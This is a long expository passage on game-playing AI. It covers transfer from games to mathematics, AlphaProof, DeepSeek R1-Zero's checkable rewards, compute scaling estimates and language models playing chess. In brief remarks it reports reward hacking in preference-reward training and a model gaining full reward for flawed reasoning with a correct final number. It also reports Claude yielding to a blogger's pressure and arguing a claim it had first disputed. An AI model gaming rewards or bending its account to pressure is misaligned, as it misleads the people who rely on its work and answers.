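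After training on the games, the model's average score rose from 47.7% to 50.6% on three sets of mathematics problems with pictures, and from 44.8% to 57.1% on geometry. On arithmetic about scenes of 3D blocks, it rose from 54.9% to 81.7%. Snake helped most with coordinates and algebraic expressions, and Rotation helped most with angles and lengths.

The controls are unusually good. Using Snake alone, the researchers compared four versions by their average over the three areas:

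| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 49.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with random moves marked as correct | 49.4% |
| Imitation of correct answers from the same game data | 47.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with correct moves | 62.3% |

Marking answers at random gave almost no gain, so practice at writing answers in the required form can't explain the improvement. Training on the same game data made the model worse at mathematics and geometry when it copied the answers, but better when it had to work them out.

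One confound is that the Snake prompts contained hints written by another model, GPT-4o, such as advice to find the nearest apple by calculating distances on the grid. Without these hints the average was still 59.5%, so most of the overall gain remained. But the score on the mathematics problems without hints was 48.0%, only 0.3 points above the original model, so almost all of the gain there depended on instructions to think mathematically.

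The 28.7-point lead at geometry that Xie and colleagues report for their model over one trained on mathematics is also less impressive than it looks. The mathematics model scored 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, where the untrained model scored 45.6%. That low score looks more like a fault in how the model gave its answers than ignorance of geometry. On the other test, the mathematics model did slightly better than Xie and colleagues' model.

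The model's total score on seven unfamiliar Atari games nearly doubled, from 1,253 to 2,251. Most of the increase came from Ms. Pac-Man, which is scored in hundreds of points. Its Pong score did not change, and its Breakout score fell from 9 to 0.

### Self-play at three small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play against themselves, as AlphaZero did. The games were noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. A player who holds the jack, the lowest card, and faces a bet should fold, because folding loses one chip and calling loses two. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move and received a reward only at the end of the game.

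Self-play caused a problem that AlphaZero did not have. Whoever moves first at noughts and crosses has an advantage, so a win says less about the quality of that player's reasoning. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average b of the results for each role in each game, and trained on

A = R − b

where R is the result, from −1 to 1. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning. Their text before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their scores outside the games fell as well.

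The researchers tested five models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. As a control, they trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
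| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The first three are base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and they gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The last two had already had that training, and gained 2.0 and 1.4. This is what we would expect if games mostly teach a model to use abilities it already has, since instruction training does the same. The game results also fit this explanation. Before the game training, the smallest model did worse at noughts and crosses than a program that moved at random. Self-play on all three games raised its average win rate over six games against one of Google's models from 18.7% to 59.5%. An ordinary instruction-trained model reached 57.6% without this practice.

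Liu and colleagues argue that particular habits of reasoning carried over from games to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 answers to mathematics problems. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of answers. The models calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of answers, presumably because fewer mathematics problems call for it. The labels show that the models had both habits, but not that they learned them from the games, and working through cases is a normal way to do mathematics.

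Models that practised against a fixed opponent learned to exploit it, and their reasoning improved less than that of models trained through self-play. KataGo's weakness suggests that self-play can leave strange gaps in a player's skill, but here it worked better than the alternatives.

### Where chess training stalled

The opposite question is how far a language model's general ability helps it learn one demanding game. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this by training three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, on chess puzzles. Each model wrote eight answers for each position, and training made the better ones more likely. In one version, only the correct move earned a reward. In another, a separate chess network scored every move by its chance of winning, so a move with a 67% chance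 earned a reward of 0.67.

The graded rewards generally worked better than the simple ones, and better than imitating correct moves. But every model levelled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved, compared with 60–80% for human experts. The researchers then trained two of the models on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning by OpenAI's o3 before the reinforcement learning. Both models gave much fuller explanations, but neither performed better and one performed worse.

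The models were held back by how little they knew about chess. When Hwang and colleagues gave them a position and up to five moves, the models never gave the resulting position correctly. Asked which of two moves was better, the best model was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. The models learned nothing useful unless the prompt listed the legal moves. They also did much worse when a knight's move was written as "g1f3", the form chess software uses, instead of "Nf3", a difference that wouldn't matter to someone who could picture the board.

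Hwang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies knowledge from pretraining but cannot supply it when it is missing. Their experiment is too small to establish that. They trained small models on 19,200 positions, once each, whereas AlphaZero learned chess strategy from scratch over 44 million games. The study does show that general reasoning is a poor substitute for knowledge of chess. Hwang and colleagues also cite a language model that other researchers trained on 20 billion tokens of chess games, which reached an Elo rating of 1788. However, they warn that such training can make a model produce fragments of chess notation instead of ordinary language.

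### What chess lessons do for children

In 2016, the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet published a meta-analysis of 24 studies on whether chess lessons make children better at other subjects. On average, children who took lessons did better than those who did not, by about a third of a standard deviation, with a larger gain in mathematics than in reading. But hardly any of the studies gave the other children a new activity too, so the gain could have come from extra attention or excitement. In a later review, Sala and Gobet found that the effect was smaller in better studies, and almost vanished when the comparison group had something equally engaging to do.

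The experiments on language models have better controls than most of those school studies, and they still show gains. A child who starts chess lessons can already compare options and think a step ahead, after years of practice. A base model's training text contains plenty of reasoning, but the model often doesn't use it when it answers a question. The two language models that had already been trained beyond the base stage are more like the child, and their gains from games were also small.

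### Whether transfer grows with scale

Training on more games added little to the gain from the first, which suggests that the games themselves weren't the source of general skill. In the work on self-play, Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's average from 34.0% to 43.4%, and adding the other two games raised it only to 44.5%. Going from one game to two made a similarly small difference in the work on Snake and Rotation. Kuhn poker has only three cards and can't contain much knowledge that applies to mathematics, so the model more likely learned a habit from it, such as checking each option before choosing. Another small game would add little once the model had that habit.

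Larger models did not clearly gain more either. Qwen3 gained 10.5 points with 4 billion parameters and 10.1 with 8 billion. These experiments covered only three games and a narrow range of model sizes, so they don't rule out a stronger effect at a larger scale. AdA improved as its training tasks became richer, but only within its own world.

Gato's failure to gain from other Atari games suggests that knowledge of a particular game hardly transfers to others. The more promising approach is for a model to carry over a way of learning and learn each game's details anew. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) describes a language-model agent that trained on Minesweeper and then, with its weights frozen, improved with experience at Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes. An agent trained on Frozen Lake did the same at Minesweeper. Both games are small grids with hidden or obvious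 dangers, and a language model already knows a good deal about each, so the result shows that such an agent can adapt, but not how much of that ability came from the first game.

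## From board games to mathematics and code: learning from checkable answers

A program can learn a game by trial and error if the rules determine what each move does and who has won. Some work outside games has the same structure. A proof checker can reject an invalid step and recognize a complete proof, and a set of tests can show whether code gives the right outputs. These results can serve as a checkable reward, which is a score that a program can compute reliably. Such a reward lets a system make millions of attempts at mathematics or programming problems and learn from the results, as AlphaZero learned from its games.

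### A proof as a game

Lean is a formal language for mathematics with a built-in proof checker. A user states a theorem, which becomes the goal, and then enters commands called tactics, which transform the goal or divide it into smaller ones. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, show the first step of a proof that every natural number is even or odd:

```
Goal:      for every natural number n, n is even or n is odd
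Tactic:    intro n
Known:     n is a natural number
New goal:  n is even or n is odd
```

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, treats theorem proving as a game. The known facts and remaining goals are the state, a tactic is an action, and Lean computes the next state. AlphaProof loses a point for each tactic, so a five-step proof scores −5 and an eight-step proof scores −8.

AlphaZero's networks choose from a fixed list of moves, but a tactic is a line of text, and there are too many possible tactics to list. AlphaProof's network is therefore a language model. It generates a few candidate tactics for each state and estimates how far the proof is from completion. A tree search much like AlphaZero's explores those candidates.

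To prove "P and Q", AlphaProof must prove both parts. If P needs three more tactics and Q needs five, it counts the pair as five steps from the end, and its search works first on the part that looks harder. Although a proof has no opponent, the harder part affects the score in the same way as an opponent's best reply in chess.

Mistakes can do more harm in theorem proving than in chess, where a weak move doesn't always lose the game. A bad tactic can leave a goal that can't be proved, and the search may waste much of its time on it.

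### Where the practice problems came from

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a pretrained language model coupled with the AlphaZero algorithm. According to Chen and Jiang, the network first learned to predict hundreds of billions of tokens of code and mathematics, then to imitate proofs that people had written in Lean. It started learning from proofs it found itself only after these two stages.

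A theorem prover can't get its problems from self-play, and people had written very little mathematics in the formal language Lean. So DeepMind used a version of its language model Gemini to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a wrong version of a problem. The training system prioritized problems that AlphaProof had never solved or had solved only sometimes.

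A program that fails at every attempt on a very hard problem has no success to learn from. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a critical challenge for language models too, and mentions a training method that discards such questions. Discarding them doesn't help in a competition. AlphaProof instead generated variants of the problem, such as simpler, more general or analogous versions, and trained on them until it could solve the original. People often approach hard problems this way. Training on the variants changed the network's weights, so AlphaProof was still learning during the contest, whereas AlphaZero's network stayed fixed during a match.

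### The olympiad of 2024

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems, worth seven points each, for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2024 AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

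AlphaProof worked under easier conditions than the students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each. Chen and Jiang estimate that its training took tens of thousands of TPU-days, at least ten times as many as AlphaZero's chess run, without adjusting for faster chips.

Nature Asia (2025) reports that the AlphaProof paper acknowledges limits on other kinds of difficult problem. Chen and Jiang are more specific, describing Olympiad mathematics as a "closed world" in which Lean's library already contains every concept a proof needs, while research often requires new concepts.

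Other provers soon did better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. It also credits Aristotle, made by the company Harmonic, with a gold-medal performance at the 2025 olympiad. Aristotle combines tree search with reasoning in ordinary language.

### How R1-Zero learned from final answers

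In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that checkable rewards could make a language model much better at mathematics without Lean or tree search. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote out its reasoning and then a final answer. The first reward came from a program that compared mathematical answers with known ones and ran tests on code. A second reward encouraged the model to follow the required format for its reasoning and answer.

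The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training rule compared them with each other. If answer i earned reward r_i, its advantage was

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training made the tokens of an answer more likely if A_i was positive and less likely if it was negative. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and all 16 have the correct format:

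| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A rare success or a rare failure among the 16 answers has a large effect on the model. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, which is why easier variants are so useful. Two other terms in the rule limit how much the model can change in one step and how far it can drift from a recent copy of itself.

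The training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition in which every answer is a number, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised accuracy to 86.7%.

The model's answers also grew much longer, although it was not rewarded for length. It began to check its work and try alternatives, and it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. Other groups used the same training method on far smaller models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these replications, covers models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek's 671 billion.

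It is less clear how much of this ability was new. If the original model had a 15.6% chance of solving each AIME problem, it would get at least one right answer in 16 attempts 93% of the time. The real figure must be lower because some problems are harder than others, but the training may largely have made occasional successes reliable. Patel's Skeptic made the same objection in 2023.

Guo and colleagues themselves say that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning. Their model's pretraining data included much mathematics and code, and even some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, which gave it plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. The case for new ability is stronger for AlphaProof, which solved a problem that nearly every contestant failed to solve, and did so by practising on problems it had generated itself.

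### Scaled, joined or new

AlphaProof and R1-Zero drew on pretraining for roughly the same things, but R1-Zero kept much less of AlphaZero.

| | AlphaProof | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| From pretraining | Knowledge of mathematics and code; the ability to write tactics | Knowledge of mathematics and code; the ability to write plausible solutions |
| Shared with AlphaZero | Tree search; a value function; learning from its own attempts | Learning from its own attempts |
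| Absent | An opponent | An opponent, a search tree and a value function |

Even the shared item in R1-Zero's column is a general feature of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's training rule is a simplified form of PPO, a standard algorithm with no particular connection to board games.

Neither reinforcement learning nor pretraining alone would have been enough at a practical scale. AlphaZero could start from random moves because every game ends in a result it can learn from, but random text almost never proves a theorem. With pretraining alone, DeepSeek's model scored 15.6%. The advance is therefore best described as a combination of the two methods, which counts against the idea that developers only had to enlarge what they had in 2017. But Gwern was already speculating in 2020 about a pretrained network inside a MuZero-like agent, so people could foresee the combination, and it took only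 a few years.

By 2026 the AlphaZero half looked less essential. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested general language models in a simple loop. The model edits a Lean proof, sees the errors, can search Lean's library, and submits the result to a checker. If the proof fails, the model summarizes what it has learned and continues. The loop doesn't specify how to divide up the problem or which lines to explore. Using this loop, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad, again from formal statements prepared in advance.

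The researchers also tested the loop on 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled, 50 of which AlphaProof had solved. DeepSeek V4 Flash also solved 50 in the loop, for an estimated 30 cents or less per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. A newer model could explain all of that difference, so it is fairer to compare systems that use the same model. On 672 Putnam problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598 in a single run of the simple loop, at about $1.08 per problem. The same model solved 597 as part of Goedel-Architect, a system that plans each proof and assigns its parts to separate agents. Goedel-Architect had four attempts and cost about $1.47 per problem.

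Moalla and colleagues present this as another case of Sutton's bitter lesson, and the comparison supports that view for hand-designed workflows. But it doesn't show that search is unnecessary, because the model still tries approaches, tests them and backs out of dead ends, and one accepted proof took 95 hours. The model now conducts the search itself instead of following a tree-search program, though it still depends on Lean to detect its errors. Human design still mattered, since Google's Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier simple loop and better in this one.

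### What the checker does not check

A proof checker verifies that a proof matches a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. Moalla and colleagues ran their system on 236 statements listed as open problems. It settled eight and "disproved" several others because their formal versions were wrong. One of these was the Poincaré conjecture, which was proved in the early 2000s but whose Lean version lacked a hypothesis.

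The same difficulty arose with a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously, with no earlier solution found in the literature. When Aristotle's first proof appeared, the problem's published wording was too vague to show what Erdős had intended. A second proof two days later, which built on a response from GPT-5.2 Pro, resolved the problem.

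Other checks are weaker than Lean's. A program can pass its tests and still fail on an untested input, and R1-Zero could receive the full reward for a bad argument that ended in the right number.

Long projects are harder to learn from, even when their results can be checked, because each result takes so long to arrive. For this reason, Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and they found that their final model was not much better at it than DeepSeek-V3. A business strategy might take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can recreate the same conditions to try it again.

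Taste is harder still, and Chen and Jiang argue that no rule can measure whether a proof is original or a concept deep. A reward for being different from known proofs might favour long-winded or wrong ones, while a reward for correctness alone encourages safe imitation. They conclude that creative mathematics needs "fundamental methodological breakthroughs". Their argument shows that nobody can write down a rule for taste, but not that programs can't learn it, since programs learned a good value function for Go that nobody could write down either. Go programs could learn from the final results of games, however, while a taste for good mathematics has to come from people's judgements or from very delayed evidence about which ideas proved fruitful.

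### Whether the gains spread

Training on checkable tasks seems to have helped less with other tasks. R1-Zero was poor at writing and general questions, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek started again from the pretrained model and alternated imitation with reinforcement learning. For tasks without a checker, it used a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers another DeepSeek model would prefer.

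The scores after each stage show what each kind of training contributed. AIME tests mathematics, GPQA tests science, and AlpacaEval and ArenaHard test how well a model answers users' requests.

| Latest stage of training | AIME | GPQA | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a few thousand conversational examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
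| Imitation of reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and reward models | 79.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The second row is the best test of whether gains extend to other kinds of task. Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the mathematics score by 15 points and the science score by 4.6. Of the two measures of general answers, one rose by 5.7 points and the other fell by 3.8. The gains extended to science, a neighbouring subject with definite answers, but hardly to tasks that depend on a reader's preferences.

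Both general scores in the last row jumped once the reward models came in, but part of that gain may be preparation for the test, because DeepSeek built its helpfulness reward model with prompts in ArenaHard's own format. DeepSeek also used preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training risked reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score well without being good. KataGo lost to an opponent that had learned to exploit its weaknesses, and a reward model is vulnerable in much the same way, since the model in training has millions of chances to find its errors. Guo and colleagues describe scaling reinforcement learning for tasks without a reliable reward as an open challenge.

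A different approach is to have a language model criticize its own work. Chen and Jiang describe Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini that writes a solution in ordinary language, looks for mistakes and revises it. It found an unexpected link to another branch of mathematics and used it to work out constants for a research paper without human help. In a survey of 700 Erdős problems listed as open, it solved four on its own and helped find existing solutions to nine more. So AI's mathematical ability extends beyond formal proofs. But human experts had to confirm which solutions were correct and new, and mathematics is unusually favourable because experts generally agree about whether a proof works.

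### Ord's exchange rate

Training on checkable rewards brought large gains at first, but further gains may take a lot more compute. In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated that using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it run three times as long when it answers.

He derived this from charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using a hundred times as much compute for inference raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using a hundred times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Multiplying its compute by r therefore has about the same effect as multiplying inference compute by √r, so a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning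 matches about a 3.2-fold increase in inference.

The early steps were nevertheless cheap, because developers had started with so little. Suppose reinforcement learning begins at 1% of the compute used in pretraining:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase in total from the row above | Equivalent increase in inference since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
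| 0.01 | 1.01 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times | 32 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The first hundredfold increase doubles the cost of training, and the second multiplies it by about 50 for the same benefit. A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had already reached the third row in July 2025.

Ord also compared this with pretraining, where each new generation of GPT models up to GPT-4 used about 100 times the compute of the last. He treated that increase as equivalent to 1,000 times the inference, and therefore to a million times the reinforcement learning. The last figure depends heavily on how much inference he assumed would match a given increase in training. In Jones's Hex experiments, 10 times the training was worth about 15 times the search. At that rate, 100 times the pretraining would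 be equivalent to 225 times the inference and about 50,000 times the reinforcement learning. Either increase in reinforcement learning is far beyond what a developer in the third row could afford.

Sparse feedback is a plausible reason for the poor rate. In pretraining, every token gives the model a correct answer to learn from, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may write 30,000 tokens and receive one verdict, right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information.

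The estimate is based on little data, though. It comes mainly from OpenAI's results on one mathematics competition, and the company had removed the numbers from the compute axes. It also describes the training methods of 2024 and 2025, and a better algorithm could change the rate. For example, a program that would otherwise fail a problem every time can learn from practicing on variants of it.

The two kinds of compute are also not simple substitutes, because extra inference would have helped much less without reinforcement learning. Ord himself credits this training with making it useful for models to think for about 30 times as long, and R1-Zero's answers grew longer as it trained.

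Later models kept improving. In the loop that Moalla and colleagues built, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 66 of the 100 settled conjectures with a limit of less than $9 per problem, while Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro needed $25. This is evidence against the view that progress would stop, though Ord had allowed for one more jump beyond GPT-5. Prices also differ between companies for reasons unrelated to model ability, and neither OpenAI nor Google has said how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

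If Ord is right, reinforcement learning on language models has no ceiling in principle but comes close to having one at any scale anyone could afford. Developers would then have to let models think for longer, which adds to the cost of every use, or find a method that learns more from each attempt.

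## Language models at chess

Deep Blue played chess better than anyone and could do nothing else. Language models can translate, write software and solve olympiad problems, but in 2025 most of them could not reliably beat an opponent that moved at random. They have improved a great deal since, and the best general models now play somewhere between an average online player and a master, still far below a specialised chess program.

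### How the tests work

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models. The model plays Black and makes each move in a separate conversation, with no record of earlier moves. It can request the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move by naming two squares, as in "e7e5". It loses if it gives three invalid replies in a row or fails to move within ten exchanges. A game that lasts 100 moves is a draw.

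Each model first played 30 games against a program that chose legal moves at random. The researchers compared reasoning models, which their developers have trained to think at length before answering, with the rest:

| | Wins | Draws | Losses by checkmate | Losses through invalid replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 45.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Other models | 0.7% | 24.6% | 2.8% | 71.9% |

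The random player rarely won by checkmate. The models mostly lost by breaking the rules, or moved pieces aimlessly until the game ended. However, OpenAI's o3 won every game when set to medium effort. Against Komodo Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength, o3 at low effort earned a rating of 758, only slightly above the chess.com average.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He et al., 2025) tested 13 models in over 800 games. Most models were given the list of legal moves with every position because they could not play effectively without it. Even so, no model beat Maia-1100, an engine built to play like a human amateur. Some lost to a player that chose moves at random, mainly by forfeit after failing to produce a legal move. Nearly all the models played badly when they had to move without writing out any reasoning.

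Google and the data science platform Kaggle launched a public contest, Game Arena, in August 2025. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, every pair of models plays more than a hundred matches, and anyone can inspect the software that connects the models to the game and enforces the rules. Google said at the launch that specialised engines would beat every model "without a doubt". In February, Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ratings, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. These ratings compare language models only with each other, so they show progress but not how a model would do against people.

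The most recent results are much better. In October 2026, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, played general models against eight chess engines of known strength, for 32 games each. On the rating scale of the chess website Lichess, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. On the same scale, Maia-1100 plays at about 1600 and the median FIDE Master (two titles below grandmaster) is at 2470. In about a year, the best general models went from losing to Maia-1100 to a rating some 600 points above it.

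Thirty-two games are too few for a precise rating. If we calculate error bars for these eight opponents using Kolasani and colleagues' method, Gemini's rating has a margin of about 175 points either way, so it is unclear from these results which of the two models is stronger. Neither was its developer's newest model by then.

### Two ratings for one model

*ChessBench* (2026), a summary that Anthropic's model Claude wrote using figures from the website chessbench.ai, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a rating of only 1149 in July 2026. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2201 should score 99.8% against one rated 1149, so Gemini's two ratings can't both be taken literally.

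The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 points to the rating of every player in a group would not change the formula's predictions, so the level of a scale depends on who is in the group and where its ratings started. Lichess players, chess.com players and FIDE's tournament players form separate groups. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard* warns that ratings from different groups are not comparable for this reason. Even Maia-1100 has a Lichess rating that differs from the number in its name.

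Researchers can link a test to a human rating scale by using engines already rated on it, as both Kolasani and Bhaskar did. But an engine's rating comes from games against its usual opponents, and the engine may be unusually strong or weak against language models. KataGo's losses to an adversary that amateurs can beat show how much results can depend on the pairing. The tests also differ in how they present the board, how long the model may think and how they penalize illegal moves. Comparisons within one test are much more reliable than comparisons between tests.

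### Losing track of the board

A common explanation for the weak play is that language models lose track of where the pieces are. A person looks at a board, but a model usually reads a line of text called FEN. In this notation a letter stands for a piece, with capitals for White, and a digit stands for that many empty squares. Two neighbouring rows might read:

```
3R4/2pP4
```

The white rook (R) is on the fourth square of the upper row, and a white pawn (P) is on the fourth square of the lower row, so the rook can't move down. Anyone looking at a board would see this at once, but a reader of the text has to count squares. If the model receives only the moves played so far, it must first replay the game.

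*ChessBench* treats this failure as the cause of all the others. Its main evidence is that Claude Opus made legal moves only 8% of the time on its own but 73% of the time when given a list of them. Losing track of the board doesn't easily explain the remaining 27%, since the model only had to copy a move from the list. The test also can't distinguish a model that has lost track of the position from one that knows the position but works out the legal moves incorrectly, as the summary acknowledges. Another reason for caution is that, according to the blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), Claude at first disputed the claim and produced the argument for it under pressure from the blogger.

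Illegal moves alone can't explain most of the weakness. The website calculates a legality score by multiplying a model's share of legal moves by its share of games without an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.81, so it made illegal moves in at most 19% of its games. A player who would otherwise break even but forfeits 19% of games scores 40.5%, a loss of about 67 Elo points. GPT-5.4 had the highest legality score, 0.915, but its rating was 120 points below Gemini's.

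Kolasani and colleagues withheld the list of legal moves from two reasoning models, both run at low effort, and got opposite results. The figures are scores against the random player, with a draw counted as half a win.

| What the model received | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Board and legal moves, on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board only, on request | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Board and legal moves, already in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |

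Without the list, Grok 3 Mini did worse than the random player, as the board-tracking explanation predicts, but o4-mini did better. That gain could be chance, since there were only 30 games per setting, but there is no sign that o4-mini needed the list. It improved most when it no longer had to ask for anything, so a large part of its trouble was with the procedure.

The ChessArena results are harder still to reconcile with the explanation. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were almost perfect at naming the piece on a square and listing its legal moves, but they still chose bad moves, and no model could beat Maia-1100. In a "blindfold" version, which supplied only the moves played so far, o3 and three other models continued to play competently.

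A player also has to keep track of positions that haven't happened yet. Bhaskar and colleagues gave models 1,000 positions from human games and counted a move as a mistake if it cut the expected chance of winning by at least 10%. The move Gemini 3.1 Pro chose avoided a mistake in 89.0% of positions, but the whole line of play it predicted was free of mistakes in only 63.0%. Some of this drop is inevitable, because a line contains several moves and each could be wrong. But trouble with imagined positions would explain how a model can describe the current board correctly and still play badly. Losing track of the current board explains much of the weak play by models from 2024 and 2025, especially those that don't reason at length, but much less of the weak play by today's best models.

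### Models trained for chess

Language models are transformers, and transformers can play chess well, so the type of neural network is not the obstacle. In 2024, DeepMind researchers trained transformers on 10 million chess games in which the engine Stockfish had scored the legal moves, producing about 15 billion scores. The largest version had 270 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-3. It learned to predict the value of each move and played the one with the highest value, without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 at fast chess on Lichess. But like Deep Blue, it could only play chess, and Stockfish had in effect done the searching in advance.

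Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton wanted a model that could play well and explain its moves. Their model, Queen, joins SmolLM3, a small general language model, to a chess network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. New layers between the two let the language model use the chess network's internal representation of the position as it writes each word.

Training had several stages. The language model first learned to read the chess network by answering questions that a program could check, such as which pieces stand on a given line, or which pieces could capture which after a given series of moves. It then imitated written analyses by GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers requested 15,000 of these from Sol at low effort, but discarded over 40% because the recommended move was illegal or a mistake.

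After that, Queen improved through a verbal version of AlphaZero's training cycle. It analysed the positions that would follow from three candidate moves, and another language model combined those analyses into an explanation of the original position. Queen then trained on the explanations whose predicted play Stockfish judged better than before. Seven rounds raised its rating from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730.

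The same team reports a rating of 514 for a version without the chess network, but comparing this with 2697 is misleading. They removed the network at an early stage, when the full model was at 1782, and did not put the reduced version through the seven rounds. The 514 also mainly reflects that the reduced version lost all 32 games. The result still shows that having the information was not enough, because the reduced version received the complete position as text and trained on the same questions about the board. A version that kept the chess network but skipped the questions also lost every game, so the language model had to learn how to use what the network represented.

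In positions with at least five good moves, Queen picked a different move from the chess network 53.8% of the time, which shows that it does not simply repeat the network's choice. But its strength depends on a narrow system and on corrections from another one, so it is poor evidence that a language model could reach grandmaster level by itself.

### What weak chess is evidence of

Reasoning helps language models at chess, but a lack of it doesn't seem to fully explain their weak play. Higher reasoning effort raised scores against the random player by up to 20 points, and Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate correlation between chess results and a coding benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol can clearly reason, since it solved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad, but it failed to find an acceptable move in 13% of ordinary chess positions. Its results suggest that reasoning developed in mathematics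 and code carries over to chess only in part.

Another interpretation is that the models merely lack practice. AlphaZero needed 44 million games, and no human becomes a grandmaster by reading. This is a good explanation of why general models fall short of masters, but not of the illegal moves and the draws against a random player in 2025, because people don't need thousands of games to avoid those. Practice also has to resemble the task. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) describes C1-4B, a small language model trained on chess reasoning, which scored 48.1% on the paper's test, compared with 40.8% for its teacher model, Gemini 3 Flash. But C1-4B lost all 32 of the full games it played in tests by Bhaskar and colleagues.

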